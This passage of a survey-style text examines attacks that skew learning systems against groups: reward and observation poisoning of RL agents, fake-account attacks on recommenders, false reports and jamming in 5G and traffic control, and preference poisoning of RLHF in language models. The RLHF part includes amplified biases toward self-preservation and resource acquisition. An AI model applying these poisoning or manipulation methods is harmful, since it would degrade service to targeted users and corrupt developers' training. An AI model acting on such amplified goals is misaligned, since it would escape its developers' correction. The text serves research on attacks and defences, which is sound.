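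These attackers know the true rewards and transitions, though not the agent's learning algorithm. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023) describes an attack that requires little of this knowledge. The attacker needs only the target policy and a large enough penalty, which is subtracted from the reward whenever the agent departs from the target action. Where actions are continuous, such as the force on a robot's joint, the penalty grows with the distance from the target action. In tests on MountainCar, where a car must rock its way up a hill, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the agents learned to act much as the attacker wanted. Some of the target policies performed well by the agent's own measure, and Xu and Singh point out that such targets are harder to detect. A policy of declining group B, at a loss of 1%,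 would be such a target.

### When no cheap attack exists

Some targets are out of reach for any attacker who can tamper only modestly with rewards. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact test for this in linear Markov decision processes, where rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features of the state and action. The test checks whether there are false rewards that leave every target action's reward unchanged and still make the target action better than each alternative by a positive margin. If such rewards exist, the attacker needs to tamper only when the agent deviates from the target, and the total tampering grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If none exist, the attacker cannot steer some standard learners without tampering that grows in proportion to the number of episodes.

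The lender passes this test, so it is vulnerable, as long as its model can assign group B a separate reward. Suppose instead that the model represents a B applicant as exactly halfway between two types of A applicant. Approving either type is part of the target, so the reward for doing so must stay at 1. The reward for approving a B applicant is then the average of the two, also 1, and the attacker cannot make declining look better. Whether an attacker can reach a biased target with little manipulation thus depends partly on how finely the agent's features separate the victims from everyone else.

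Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues checked the test on simplified linear versions of HalfCheetah, MountainCar and Pendulum, a balancing task. The attacker's target behaviours included running backwards and climbing the wrong hill. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the environments the test classed as vulnerable and failed in 88% to 93% of those it classed as robust. The theorem covers only the linear versions, so it gives no guarantee for the original tasks.

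### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A fixed attack gives the same false reward whenever the agent takes a given action in a given state. An adaptive attack also takes the agent's current estimates into account. Zhang and colleagues study both against Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated Q-values and moves one entry toward the latest result after each step.

Suppose the lender's agent moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each reward it receives. A fixed attacker who subtracts 0.3 from the reward for every approval of a B applicant pulls the estimate for approving from 10 toward 9.7. After 11 approvals, it falls below 9.8, the estimate for declining. An adaptive attacker who can see the agent's table of estimates subtracts 3 from the reward for a single approval, which lowers the estimate to 9.7. The total change to the rewards is about the same, but the adaptive attacker needs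 one decision instead of 11 and must be able to make a much larger single change.

The difference becomes very large when the agent rarely visits the states the attacker cares about. A fixed attack makes the target policy optimal, but the agent must try every action in every state to discover this. In a row of states where the agent prefers to move right and the attacker's target lies at the far left, the agent reaches the target only through a run of random moves to the left. Each extra state makes such a run less likely by a constant factor, so the time the attack takes can grow exponentially with the number of states.

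An adaptive attacker uses false rewards to lead the agent to the most distant target state, changes which action the agent prefers there, and then moves on to the next most distant. Along the way, the attacker chooses rewards that do not undo its earlier changes. Zhang and colleagues prove that in grid-like worlds the number of steps this takes grows only polynomially with the number of states. They assume that the attacker can make large changes to the rewards and that the number of target states is at most on the order of the logarithm of the total number of states.

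Zhang and colleagues tested attacks in an environment with five states in a row. Over 100,000 steps, the agent's preferences still differed from the target for about 9,430 steps under a fixed attack limited to changes of 0.2 per step, and for about 30 under an adaptive attack limited to changes of 1. Part of the adaptive attack's advantage comes from its higher limit. When they lowered the limit to 0.1, the best adaptive attacks they found did no better than fixed ones.

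They also derive limits below which an attack must fail. For the lender, no attacker restricted to changes of less than 0.01 per decision can enforce the target in the long run, while a fixed attack is certain to work if it can make changes above 0.19. The theorems don't determine whether an attack can succeed between these limits. In this simple case, a fixed attack works just above 0.1 by lowering the reward for approving and raising the reward for declining.

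For a biased lender, the exponential gap may matter little, since applicants from group B arrive without any steering. The restriction to a few target states could matter more, because a real agent would distinguish applicants by income, debts and much else. A target biased against a whole group would then span many states, and the polynomial guarantee might not cover it.

### Attackers that learn

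Designing an adaptive attack by hand is laborious, so researchers often train the attacker by reinforcement learning, treating the victim and its environment together as the attacker's environment. In the version by Zhang and colleagues, the attacker observes the victim's state, action, reward and Q-table, then chooses how to change the reward. It scores higher the closer the Q-table comes to the target. When trained from scratch, this attacker never achieved every target action. When training started from the hand-designed attack, the attacker improved on that design, in one grid world forcing the target policy in about 500 steps instead of 1,000.

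The attacker's reward is whatever its designer chooses. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 survey of attacks and defences, describes attackers trained on specially crafted rewards. The experiments in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) include two attacks that use the victim's own predictions to choose false observations. One picks those with the highest predicted safety cost, the other those with the highest predicted reward. A measure of unfairness $U$ could fill the same role. For example, the attacker could receive

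$$g_t = (U_t - U_{t-1}) - \lambda L_t$$

at each step, where $L_t$ is the reward the victim loses and $\lambda$ sets how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. Added up over a run without discounting, the first part equals the total rise in unfairness. The attacker would have to keep a running record of how each group has fared, because $U$ depends on past decisions.

Many learned attacks falsify what a policy observes after training. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that this amounts to replacing the policy. If the attacker shows the victim $h(s)$ whenever the true state is $s$, the victim behaves as though its policy were $\pi(\cdot \mid h(s))$. Their method, PA-AD, has two components. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides which way to push the victim's action probabilities. An "actor" computes the false observation,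 within a fixed distance of the true one, that pushes them furthest in that direction. The director has far fewer options to explore than an attacker who must choose every pixel of an image. Unlike attacks that treat each step separately, it can also plan ahead to lead the victim into bad states.

The director's reward is the negative of the victim's. In the video game Pong, PA-AD lowered one agent's score from 21, the maximum, to −21, the minimum, by changing pixel values by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of the same size had no effect. Sun and colleagues prove that an optimal director produces the strongest possible attack, and the proof holds for any reward function and any fixed victim. It should therefore apply if an unfairness score replaced the game score, provided the state included the running record.

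PA-AD requires access to the victim's policy, but other attacks need less access. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026), the attacker learns from recordings of safe behaviour and uses its own models to search for false observations, without querying the victim.

*RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) targets behaviours that are easier to recognise than to express as a formula. A person compares pairs of short clips and chooses the one closer to the behaviour they want. These comparisons train a reward model, which is used to train an "intention policy" that performs the behaviour. The adversary then learns to falsify the victim's observations so that the victim's actions match the intention policy, with extra weight on the moments that matter most. In tests on simulated robot arms, with a program that always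 gave correct answers in place of the human judge, RAT made victims do the opposite of their task in 92–99% of trials. In a separate test, removing the intention policy reduced success rates from 81–99% to 0–22%.

Researchers tested most of these targeted attacks on games, toy grids and simulated robots, and did not measure fairness. Because the attacker chooses the target, we can infer that the attacks could also be used to discriminate. This inference is fairly safe for reward poisoning, where the theorems cover any target that meets their conditions. It is weaker for observation attacks, because a small change to an observation can alter a decision only if the policy is sensitive to that change. For example, an attacker can easily push an applicant just above the lender's cut-off below it, but may be unable to do the same to an applicant far above it.

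### Fake users that widen a gender gap

Wang and Ge (2026), in *Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems*, trained a reinforcement learning attacker on a measure of unfairness. Its victims were two conventional recommenders, NCF and LightGCN, which learn from a stored record of what users watched or listened to. The study therefore shows that a learned attacker can pursue unfairness directly, but not what happens to a victim that learns by reinforcement.

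The attacker fills each fake account with items one at a time, never repeating an item. It bases each choice on the network of real and fake users and the items already picked for that account. When the account is full, a second policy labels it male or female. The attacker has no access to the victim recommender's internals, so it trains against a substitute. At intervals it retrains the substitute on the real data plus the fake accounts, and its reward is the resulting parity gap between men and women in average recommendation quality. During training, quality is measured by the F1 score, which is high when a list contains many items the user went on to choose and misses few of them. The substitute includes a penalty for treating the genders differently, to prepare the attacker for victims that have one.

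Wang and Ge used MovieLens, which has 6,040 users and about a million interactions with films, and Last.fm, which has 587 users and about 160,000 interactions with songs. They added 180 fake accounts with 160 items each to MovieLens, equal to about 3% of its interactions, and 60 with 300 items each to Last.fm, equal to about 11%. No earlier fairness attack on recommenders existed for comparison, so they adapted Revisit, an attack designed to promote chosen items, and AttackMLFair, the influence attack that Mehrabi and colleagues had built for classifiers. The table gives the gap in F1 between men and women, in percentage points, for lists of 50 recommendations. "Fair" marks victim models trained with a fairness penalty.

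| Victim and dataset | No attack | Revisit | AttackMLFair | Wang and Ge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF, MovieLens | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| LightGCN, MovieLens | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| NCF, Last.fm | 2.00 | 2.58 | 1.85 | 2.71 |
| LightGCN, Last.fm | 2.31 | 1.90 | 1.83 | 2.61 |
| NCF fair, MovieLens | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LightGCN fair, MovieLens | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| NCF fair, Last.fm | 1.64 | 1.61 | 0.99 | 1.96 |
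| LightGCN fair, Last.fm | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 2.49 |

The learned attack widened the F1 gap in all eight cases, by an average of 67% for ordinary victims and 89% for those with fairness training. AttackMLFair narrowed the gap in six of the eight. On NDCG, a measure that gives more credit for good items near the top of the list, the learned attack widened the gap by an average of 297% and 1,260%, respectively. These percentages are high largely because some gaps were tiny to begin with; one rose from 0.05 to 1.25 points. Each rival attack also beat the learned one on NDCG in one case.

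Several of the absolute changes are small, and Wang and Ge's tables do not report the spread across repeated runs. It is therefore hard to tell how much of a change is chance when, for example, the gap between men's and women's F1 scores widens from 0.08 to 0.23 points. A wider gap also does not always mean that one group did worse. In this example, women's score stayed at 2.91 while men's rose from 3.00 to 3.14.

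The attack did the clearest harm to LightGCN on Last.fm. Fairness training had cut the gap between men's and women's F1 scores from 2.31 to 0.93 points, but the attack raised it to 2.49, almost as high as the 2.61 for the attacked model without fairness training. Women's F1 score fell from 14.09 to 11.57, and men's from 15.02 to 14.06.

Further tests on NCF with the Last.fm data suggest that the attacker needs less data and fewer fake accounts than it had in the main experiments. The attack was fairly strong when the attacker saw only 30% of the training data. It worked best with 20 fake accounts, a third of the number used there, and with about as many songs per account as a typical real user has.

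## False reports and jamming in shared networks and roads

The fake accounts in the recommender attack changed what the system learned. Many allocation systems can be attacked more easily, because the users competing for a resource also supply the data that a trained policy uses to divide it. A base station decides which phones to serve partly from their reports of their own reception, and a connected traffic signal uses messages from vehicles to choose which road gets a green light. An attacker can mount an observation attack on such a system by sending false data about itself.

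Suppose a signal divides 60 seconds of green among four roads in proportion to the queue $q_i$ reported for each, so that road $i$ gets $60\,q_i / \sum_j q_j$ seconds. If ten cars wait on each road and every report is accurate, each road gets 15 seconds. If a false report puts 30 cars on one road, that road gets 30 seconds and the others get 10 each. Because the total is fixed, the other roads lose a third of their green time even though their reports are accurate. In the lending example, by contrast, an applicant who lies mainly changes the decision about that applicant.

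Attackers may use false reports or jamming to deprive particular users of resources, to get more for themselves, or to cause as many failures as possible. In the last case, unequal harm is a by-product. Researchers often treat all of these as attacks on performance and measure only throughput or delay, so readers have to infer the unfairness. All the experiments below are simulations, although one connects its simulator to real network-control software.

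### Starving the other users of a wireless network

Le, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *FGGM*, attacked a learned scheduler for a 5G base station that can serve up to four users at once. In each one-millisecond slot, the scheduler picks a set of users. For each user, it observes the state of the radio channel, the data rate the user could get now, and the user's average rate so far. Its reward is

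$$\sum_{l} \frac{x_l\, r_l}{R_l}$$

where $x_l$ is 1 if the scheduler serves user $l$ and 0 otherwise, $r_l$ is the user's rate in that slot, and $R_l$ is the average rate so far. Dividing by $R_l$ favours users who have received little, a goal engineers call proportional fairness.

In the main tests, half the users are attackers who work together: four out of eight in a small network and eight out of 16 in a larger one. They have a copy of the trained scheduler. It includes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the observations from training, which the scheduler uses to put its inputs on a common scale. The attackers do not know the victims' channels, but they can use these statistics to estimate the range in which the victims' observations will probably fall. For each set of users $a$ that includes a victim, they then compute a ceiling $\overline{Q}$ on the scheduler's estimated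 Q-value:

$$Q(o_{\text{adv}}, o_{\text{vic}}, a) \le \overline{Q}(o_{\text{adv}}, a) \quad \text{for every } o_{\text{vic}} \text{ within } \mu \pm \delta\sigma$$

Here $o_{\text{adv}}$ and $o_{\text{vic}}$ are the attackers' and victims' observations, and $\delta$ sets the width of the range. The attackers adjust their own false channel data to lower these ceilings. Because each ceiling covers the whole range, they can compute the false data once and keep using it as the victims move. The method does not guarantee that the scheduler will exclude the victims, because that also requires some set without them to score higher.

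In the network of eight, the scheduler selected victims with a probability of 13.8%, compared with 17.5% when the attackers sent random channel data. The data rate of the worst-served victim fell from 88.5 MB/s without an attack to 26.6 MB/s, a loss of 70%. A simpler attack, which optimised the false data against a random sample of possible victim channels, reduced that rate to 52.3 MB/s. In the network of 16, the loss was 46%. A single attacker there did much less damage, reducing victims' rates by 9.5% more than random data did.

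Jain's index also fell, though Le and colleagues plot the drop without stating its size. They compute the index from the running averages $R_l$, which give half their weight to the latest slot. The index therefore measures evenness over a few milliseconds, so a user who is only waiting for a turn can score badly.

In the network of 16, the attack had no effect on the proportional fairness score, which is the scheduler's own reward. A short calculation suggests why. If the scheduler serves a user in a share $p$ of slots at rate $r$, the user's long-run average is $R = pr$, and the user adds $p \times r/(pr) = 1$ to the average reward, whether $p$ is 20% or 2%. The calculation is only approximate here because the experiment used very short averages, but it shows that an operator monitoring this fairness score could miss a user who was being starved.

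A scheduler that does no learning can have a similar weakness. Barker, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *PRB Starvation at Slot Time via Rank Indicator Inflation*, simulated a conventional scheduler with four users. In each slot, it gives every radio block to the user with the highest ratio of current rate to average data delivered. The attacker overstates how many separate data streams it can receive at once. The base station then sends more than the attacker can decode, so the transmission fails and the attacker's average stays near zero. Because the scheduler divides by that average, the attacker's ratio becomes very large and it gets every block in the next slot too.

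The attacker took 94–95% of the slots and received no data. An honest user's longest wait for a slot rose from typically about 5 ms without an attack to 41–56 ms. This was possible because the rule meant to help neglected users treats a user whose transmissions keep failing as neglected.

Jain's index shows this attack more clearly when applied to allocated blocks than to delivered data. Barker and colleagues found that the index for blocks fell from 0.997 to 0.28. For delivered data, it was about 0.72, close to the 0.75 they measured when the base station served the four users in turn. In both cases, three users received similar amounts of data and the fourth received none, which gives an index of about 3/4 however little the three receive. The two values are therefore similar even though the attacker took most of the other users' turns under the conventional scheduler and wasted only its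 own under rotation.

### Lying for a larger share

Qu, Tang and Ma, in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control Systems* (first version 2021), studied how drivers could shorten their journeys by sending false messages to a traffic signal controlled by deep reinforcement learning. In their system, CollusionVeh, a group of vehicles communicate to coordinate the attack and learn over repeated episodes which messages to send. The colluders significantly reduced their total travel time, but the benefit shrank as the group grew.

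The four-road example suggests a reason. The table shows each road's green time in seconds when every lying road reports 30 cars instead of 10.

| Lying roads | Green per lying road | Green per honest road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 15 |
| 1 | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 |
| 4 | 15 | – |

Roads with inflated queue reports compete for the same 60 seconds of green time, and once every road's report is inflated, none gains. A learned signal won't divide green time exactly in proportion to reported queues, but the same limit applies. In this example, each additional false report also makes things worse for the roads with honest reports, so the harm to them can grow even as the colluders' benefit shrinks. The main result of Qu and colleagues concerns the colluders' own travel time, so the harm to other drivers has to be inferred.

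Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulated a real junction in Cologne with a learned signal that chooses a new phase every ten seconds. The signal bases its choice on the reported queue in each of eight lanes and the waiting time of the vehicle at the front. The attacker controls the reports from one road, sees only that road's traffic and the phase the signal displays, and can add up to a fixed number of imaginary vehicles to each of that road's two lanes. It trains a rough imitation of the signal's policy by watching the signal, then uses the imitation to choose its false reports.

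The table gives average waiting times in seconds when the limit is ten imaginary vehicles per lane. The last column also includes vehicles elsewhere in the simulated network, so it is not an average of the other two.

| Attack | Attacker's road | Other roads | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
| Learned false reports | 1.7 | 14.8 | 15.4 |
| Always report the maximum | 2.1 | 18.3 | 17.5 |
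| Random inflation | 1.1 | 9.2 | 9.8 |

The learned attack widened the gap in waiting time between the other roads and the attacker's from 1.0 to 13.1 seconds. It cut the wait on the attacker's road by half a second and added 11.6 seconds on the others. The signal favoured the attacker's road, raising its share of green time from 46% to 66%. The attack also worked on five separately trained signals, raising the overall average wait from 5.4 to 11.9 seconds.

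An attacker who wanted only a shorter wait would have done best with random inflation, which halved the wait on its own road and did less harm to the others. Always reporting the maximum did the most harm and barely helped the attacker. Saleh and colleagues designed one version of their learned attack to disrupt traffic and another to win green time, but they do not clearly separate the results. They attribute the split in waiting times to the selfish version, but their comparison of methods lists the same figures for the disruptive one. Because both versions can lie only by reporting a longer queue on the attacker's own road, an investigator would struggle to identify the motive from the reports alone.

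This attack is easy to notice because the average wait nearly triples. Switching to fixed signal timings would remove the attacker's influence, since the signal would ignore false reports, but the average wait would be longer. Fixed timings produced an average wait of 38.9 seconds at this junction, far longer than under any attack in the table. Even when the attacker could add 20 imaginary vehicles per lane, the learned attack raised the average only to 27.2 seconds.

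An attacker can also plant a backdoor that later makes a system favour them. *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems* (2023) describes a traffic signal that behaves almost normally until a vehicle makes a particular manoeuvre. The signal then bases its decisions only on the waiting time of the attacker's vehicle. A test that doesn't include the manoeuvre would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

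The party seeking an advantage may also be a company. Aizikovich, Mimran and colleagues (*Rogue Cell*, 2025) considered mobile networks in which different operators run different cells and may earn money for each phone they serve. Their traffic-steering system does not use reinforcement learning, but it relies on forecasts of service quality based on reports from the competing cells. They connected a simulator with six cells and 50 phones to real network-control software. One cell falsified its performance reports so that the system would forecast better service there.

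The lying cell's average number of phones rose from 4.27 to 10.61, while a neighbour's fell from 14.34 to 8.21. The lying cell had started with the fewest phones and the neighbour with the most, so the attack made the distribution more even. Jain's index, calculated from the averages that Aizikovich and colleagues report for all six cells, rises from 0.79 to 0.84. Judged by this index alone, the fraud would look like an improvement in fairness. A merit-based test could catch it by checking whether the phones that moved got better service from the lying cell.

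### Jamming and its unequal effects

A jammer transmits interference to make someone else's transmission fail. A base station that uses reinforcement learning records the failure as a lower reward. Jamming is therefore a physical form of reward poisoning, and it requires neither a false report nor access to the base station's software.

In *How to Attack and Defend NextG Radio Access Network Slicing*, Shi, Sagduyu and colleagues (2021) used jamming against network slicing, in which an operator divides one cell's radio blocks among services with different needs. Their simulated base station used Q-learning to allocate 11 blocks to requests from 30 users. The attacker trained its own Q-learning agent to choose up to five blocks to jam, rewarding it for each failure notice it detected from a user's device.

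After the jamming stopped, the base station took 2,038 slots to recover, compared with 1,365 after an attack that maximised immediate failures and 1,202 after random jamming. Each slot lasts 0.23 ms, so even the longest recovery took less than half a second. Shi and colleagues count the base station as recovered when its average reward over the previous 1,000 slots returns to normal. That average includes slots from the attack until 1,000 slots after it ends, so much of each recovery time comes from how they measure it.

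The published results give only total reward, weighted by each request's priority, so they do not show which users lost service. At the worst point, the average reward fell by 2.71 from its normal level of 3.03. This was close to a general outage, and any inequality would have been in how the little remaining service was shared.

One of their defences stops the base station's learning if its average reward falls by 10%. If the 30 users contribute equally to that reward, cutting one off completely lowers it by only about 3%, so this defence would miss an attack on a single user. Their other defences make the base station's choices less predictable or send misleading failure notices to confuse the attacker. In a smaller test with five blocks, two of which the attacker could jam, a combination of defences shortened recovery from 1,100 slots to 918.

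In *Adversarial Attacks in AI-Driven RAN Slicing*, Tashman and Cherkaoui (2026) measured the harm to each service separately. Their simulated base station has 11 blocks and serves three kinds of traffic. Each kind has a service agreement that sets a minimum data rate and a minimum success rate for requests over the last 20 slots.

| Service | Blocks needed | Slots with a request | Required success rate |
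|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile broadband | 5 | 60% | 85% |
| Low-latency links, such as industrial control | 3 | 40% | 95% |
| Machine traffic, such as sensors | 1 | 30% | 80% |

The attacker can jam five blocks at a time and earns a point for each transmission that fails. It can use all five on broadband, or four on the other two services together. It learned to attack the two services that need fewer blocks, and their violation rates rose to similarly high levels while broadband was barely affected.

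The traffic figures suggest that the attacker's choice of which services to jam was close. If the attacker must act before knowing which services have requests, and the base station serves every request, jamming broadband causes an average of 0.6 failures per slot, while jamming the other two services causes $0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7$. If broadband had requests in 75% of slots, jamming it would cause more failures than jamming the other two. The unequal harm therefore came from the sizes of the services and their traffic, and a modest change in either could have shifted it to different users.

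The attack also differs from false reporting in who benefits. The three services need nine blocks in total and the base station has 11, so it can serve all of them at once. Broadband gained nothing when the other two failed. In the traffic example, every second of green light that one road lost went to another.

After the jamming stopped, broadband recovered fastest, and its violation rate quickly fell to zero. The low-latency and machine services took longer, but all three eventually improved and the average reward returned to normal. Tashman and Cherkaoui plot the recovery but do not say how long it took. They also say all three services failed persistently before the recovery, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that the attack barely affected broadband.

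They attribute the slower recoveries to stricter service requirements and to the 20-slot window. Stricter requirements cannot explain the delay for machine traffic, which has the lowest required success rate of the three. The window can account for at most 20 slots of delay, because after that it no longer contains any jammed transmissions. A longer delay could come from what the base station learned during the attack. It earned nothing from serving the two jammed services, so it may have stopped choosing them, and their infrequent requests would then give it fewer chances to correct the mistake. Recording how often the base station chose each service after the jamming ended could test this explanation.

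## Poisoned feedback and bias in language models

A traffic signal or wireless scheduler gets its reward from measurements such as waiting times and data rates. No instrument measures whether a chatbot's answer is good, so developers ask people to judge its answers and train it on their judgements. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot is the agent, an answer is an action, and the entities are the people who use it. Tampering with the judgements is called preference poisoning, and it could teach a chatbot to serve one group of users worse than another.

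RLHF usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Attackers can poison that stage too, and *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists it among several points of entry. The clearest measurements of group disparity come from supervised fine-tuning, while most experiments on RLHF itself measured other harms.

### From comparisons to a trained model

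Developers start by collecting comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a person called an annotator sees two answers and marks the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a separate program that gives every answer a score $r(x,y)$. It usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the chance that answer $y$ beats answer $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

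Training sets the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. If $y$ wins a share $p$ of many comparisons with $y'$, the difference between their scores approaches $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. This difference is 0 for an even split and $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ if $y$ wins 80% of the time.

Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning, typically an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting policy $\pi_0$. In the ideal case the trained policy is

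$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the optimisation and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Some developers skip part of this process. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Best-of-$N$ sampling leaves the policy unchanged, draws $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score.

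### What a few reversed comparisons can do

Suppose a medical chatbot answers 90% of ordinary questions in full and refuses the other 10%, whoever asks. Its developers collect 10,000 comparisons between a full answer and a refusal, of which 200 concern users from group B. Annotators prefer the full answer 80% of the time. An adversary reverses 80 of the group B comparisons, or 0.8% of the dataset, so full answers are preferred in only 40% of that group's comparisons. The score difference for group B changes from 1.39 in favour of full answers to 0.41 in favour of refusals.

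The table shows how often each group then gets a full answer. The last column is the demographic parity gap.

| Optimisation strength $\beta$ | Other users | Group B | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 1 | 97.3% | 85.7% | 11.6 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 72.7% | 27.1 |
| 10 | 100% | 13.5% | 86.5 |

Every row uses the same comparisons, so the gap grows only because the optimisation is stronger. If group B makes up 2% of users, the overall rate of full answers at $\beta = 3$ rises from 90% to about 99%. A developer who tracks only that rate would conclude that training had worked well.

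The example assumes that the reward model can infer from the prompt who is asking and scores group B's prompts separately. A real reward model generalises across prompts, so the 9,800 untouched comparisons would partly offset the false ones. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that comparisons affect the learned policy less directly and less predictably than numerical rewards do.

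### When training makes a bias grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived an exact condition for this kind of growth. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but their result holds for any yes-or-no property of an answer. If the starting policy gives biased answers with probability $p$, training changes that probability by

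$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over biased answers and $m_0$ is the same average over the rest. If the starting policy never gives a biased answer, $p$ is 0 and this kind of training cannot produce one.

Because the averages are exponential, a few very high scores can outweigh many low ones. Suppose 10% of a model's answers are biased. Nine in ten of these beat unbiased answers 40% of the time, and the rest win 99% of the time. Biased answers then win only about 46% of comparisons overall, so an auditor who only counted wins would conclude that annotators disliked the bias. But with $\beta = 1$ and equal scores for all unbiased answers, $m_1$ is 10.5 times $m_0$, and training raises the share of biased answers from 10% to 54%.

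Shapira and colleagues checked the theory by scoring answers with public reward models. On 30–40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, answers that agreed with the mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. Best-of-$N$ sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief, but they did not test this remedy, and it requires a reliable detector for the unwanted behaviour. Detecting unequal treatment would be harder, because a single refusal looks the same whether or not the model would have answered someone else.

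### Who tilts the comparisons

An outside adversary needs some way to access the developer's data. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) considers a malicious version of the software that developers use to run RLHF. In its scenario, a developer wants to reduce hate speech about gender, race, origin, sexuality, religion or age. The platform finds the comparisons that involve such speech and reverses some or all of them.

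The experiment used 6,192 comparisons, a quarter of which involved hate speech. Reversing all the hate-speech comparisons lowered one reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 65.7% to 59.1%, and another's from 66.7% to 63.4%. Random guessing would score 50%, so the first model lost about two fifths of its advantage over chance. A developer without an untampered model for comparison could easily blame the low accuracy on difficult data.

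Entezami and Naseh then used the corrupted reward models to train three versions of GPT-2, an early language model. An uncorrupted reward model generally gave these versions' answers lower scores, and the answers changed noticeably even when the platform had reversed only a quarter of the targeted comparisons. The largest version had 762 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The study also pooled all six categories, so it does not show whether any group fared worse than another.

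Many chatbots invite users to vote answers up or down, and some developers train on those votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed, in experiments on models with about 7 billion parameters, that one ordinary user could change a model's behaviour for everyone using only prompts and votes. The experiments mostly used KTO, a training method designed for such votes. When 200 of 2,000 votes were malicious, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in up to 65% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 5% before. Its general knowledge scores barely changed.

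The attack's success depended mainly on the number of malicious votes rather than their share. In a test with false financial news, 100 malicious votes among 10,000 honest ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, up from 34%. The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. With 5,000 malicious votes among 10,000, false claims appeared in only 16% of answers. However, a separate attack got the model to write insecure code in 60% of cases. Hillel and colleagues did not test whether votes could make a model treat groups differently.

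Comparisons can be skewed even when every annotator is honest. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that changes in annotators' state can bias their choices, and that the reward model learns this bias. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on prompts and answers in mainstream American English and on machine translations of the same text into African American English. The models' agreement with the recorded preferences was on average 4 percentage points lower on the translations, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17 models.

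All 17 models also gave the translated answers lower scores. But on pairs of texts written by people, only six models scored the mainstream version higher on average. Unnatural translations may therefore explain part of the first result. The human-written texts also had no prompts, which could also have affected the scores.

### A bias that accompanies good answers

Annotators usually compare answers from the model being trained. If its biased answers are also its best ones, honest annotators will choose them, and the data will not record why. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) showed that RLHF can then amplify the bias along with the quality, even if nobody falsifies a comparison.

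Hahm and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to link answer quality to the word "AI", a harmless stand-in for a bias. On prompts containing a common phrase, the model gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness in place of human annotators. In 41% of the resulting pairs, only the preferred answer contained the word, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. Human annotators produced a similar split of 36% to 1%. When given pairs with similar content, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the answer without the word, so quality had driven its earlier rankings.

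The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19% to 100% under both PPO and DPO. The starting rates suggest that only about a quarter of the test prompts contained the phrase, so training must have made "AI" appear in answers to other prompts too. Best-of-16 sampling raised the share from 20% to 60%.

In another version, the link between the word and quality held for all prompts. The share of answers with the word then rose from 45% to 65% with two samples and to 97% with 16. The 65% is close to the maximum for two samples, $1 - 0.546^2 = 70\%$, which would have occurred if the reward model had always scored an answer with the word above one without it.

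Hahm and colleagues repeated the best-of-$N$ test with nine more biases:

- **Propaganda:** sexism, populism and militarism
- **Brand promotion:** Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike
- **Goals of the model's own:** self-preservation, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning

All nine grew. The sexism test counted answers claiming that one gender is superior, so its results are evidence of biased content. It did not measure whether the model served men and women differently, which would be a parity gap.

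The amplification depended on the link between bias and quality. When biased answers were only slightly better than the rest, best-of-16 sampling raised their share from 11% to 33%, but when they were no better, their share did not grow. Four independent reward models that penalised the word still amplified it, because they gave higher scores to the better answers. Hahm and colleagues also trained two ordinary models with PPO, using reward models built from the skewed comparisons. The share of answers containing the word rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. The comparisons alone can therefore pass on a bias, but the effect was far smaller than in the model with the built-in link.

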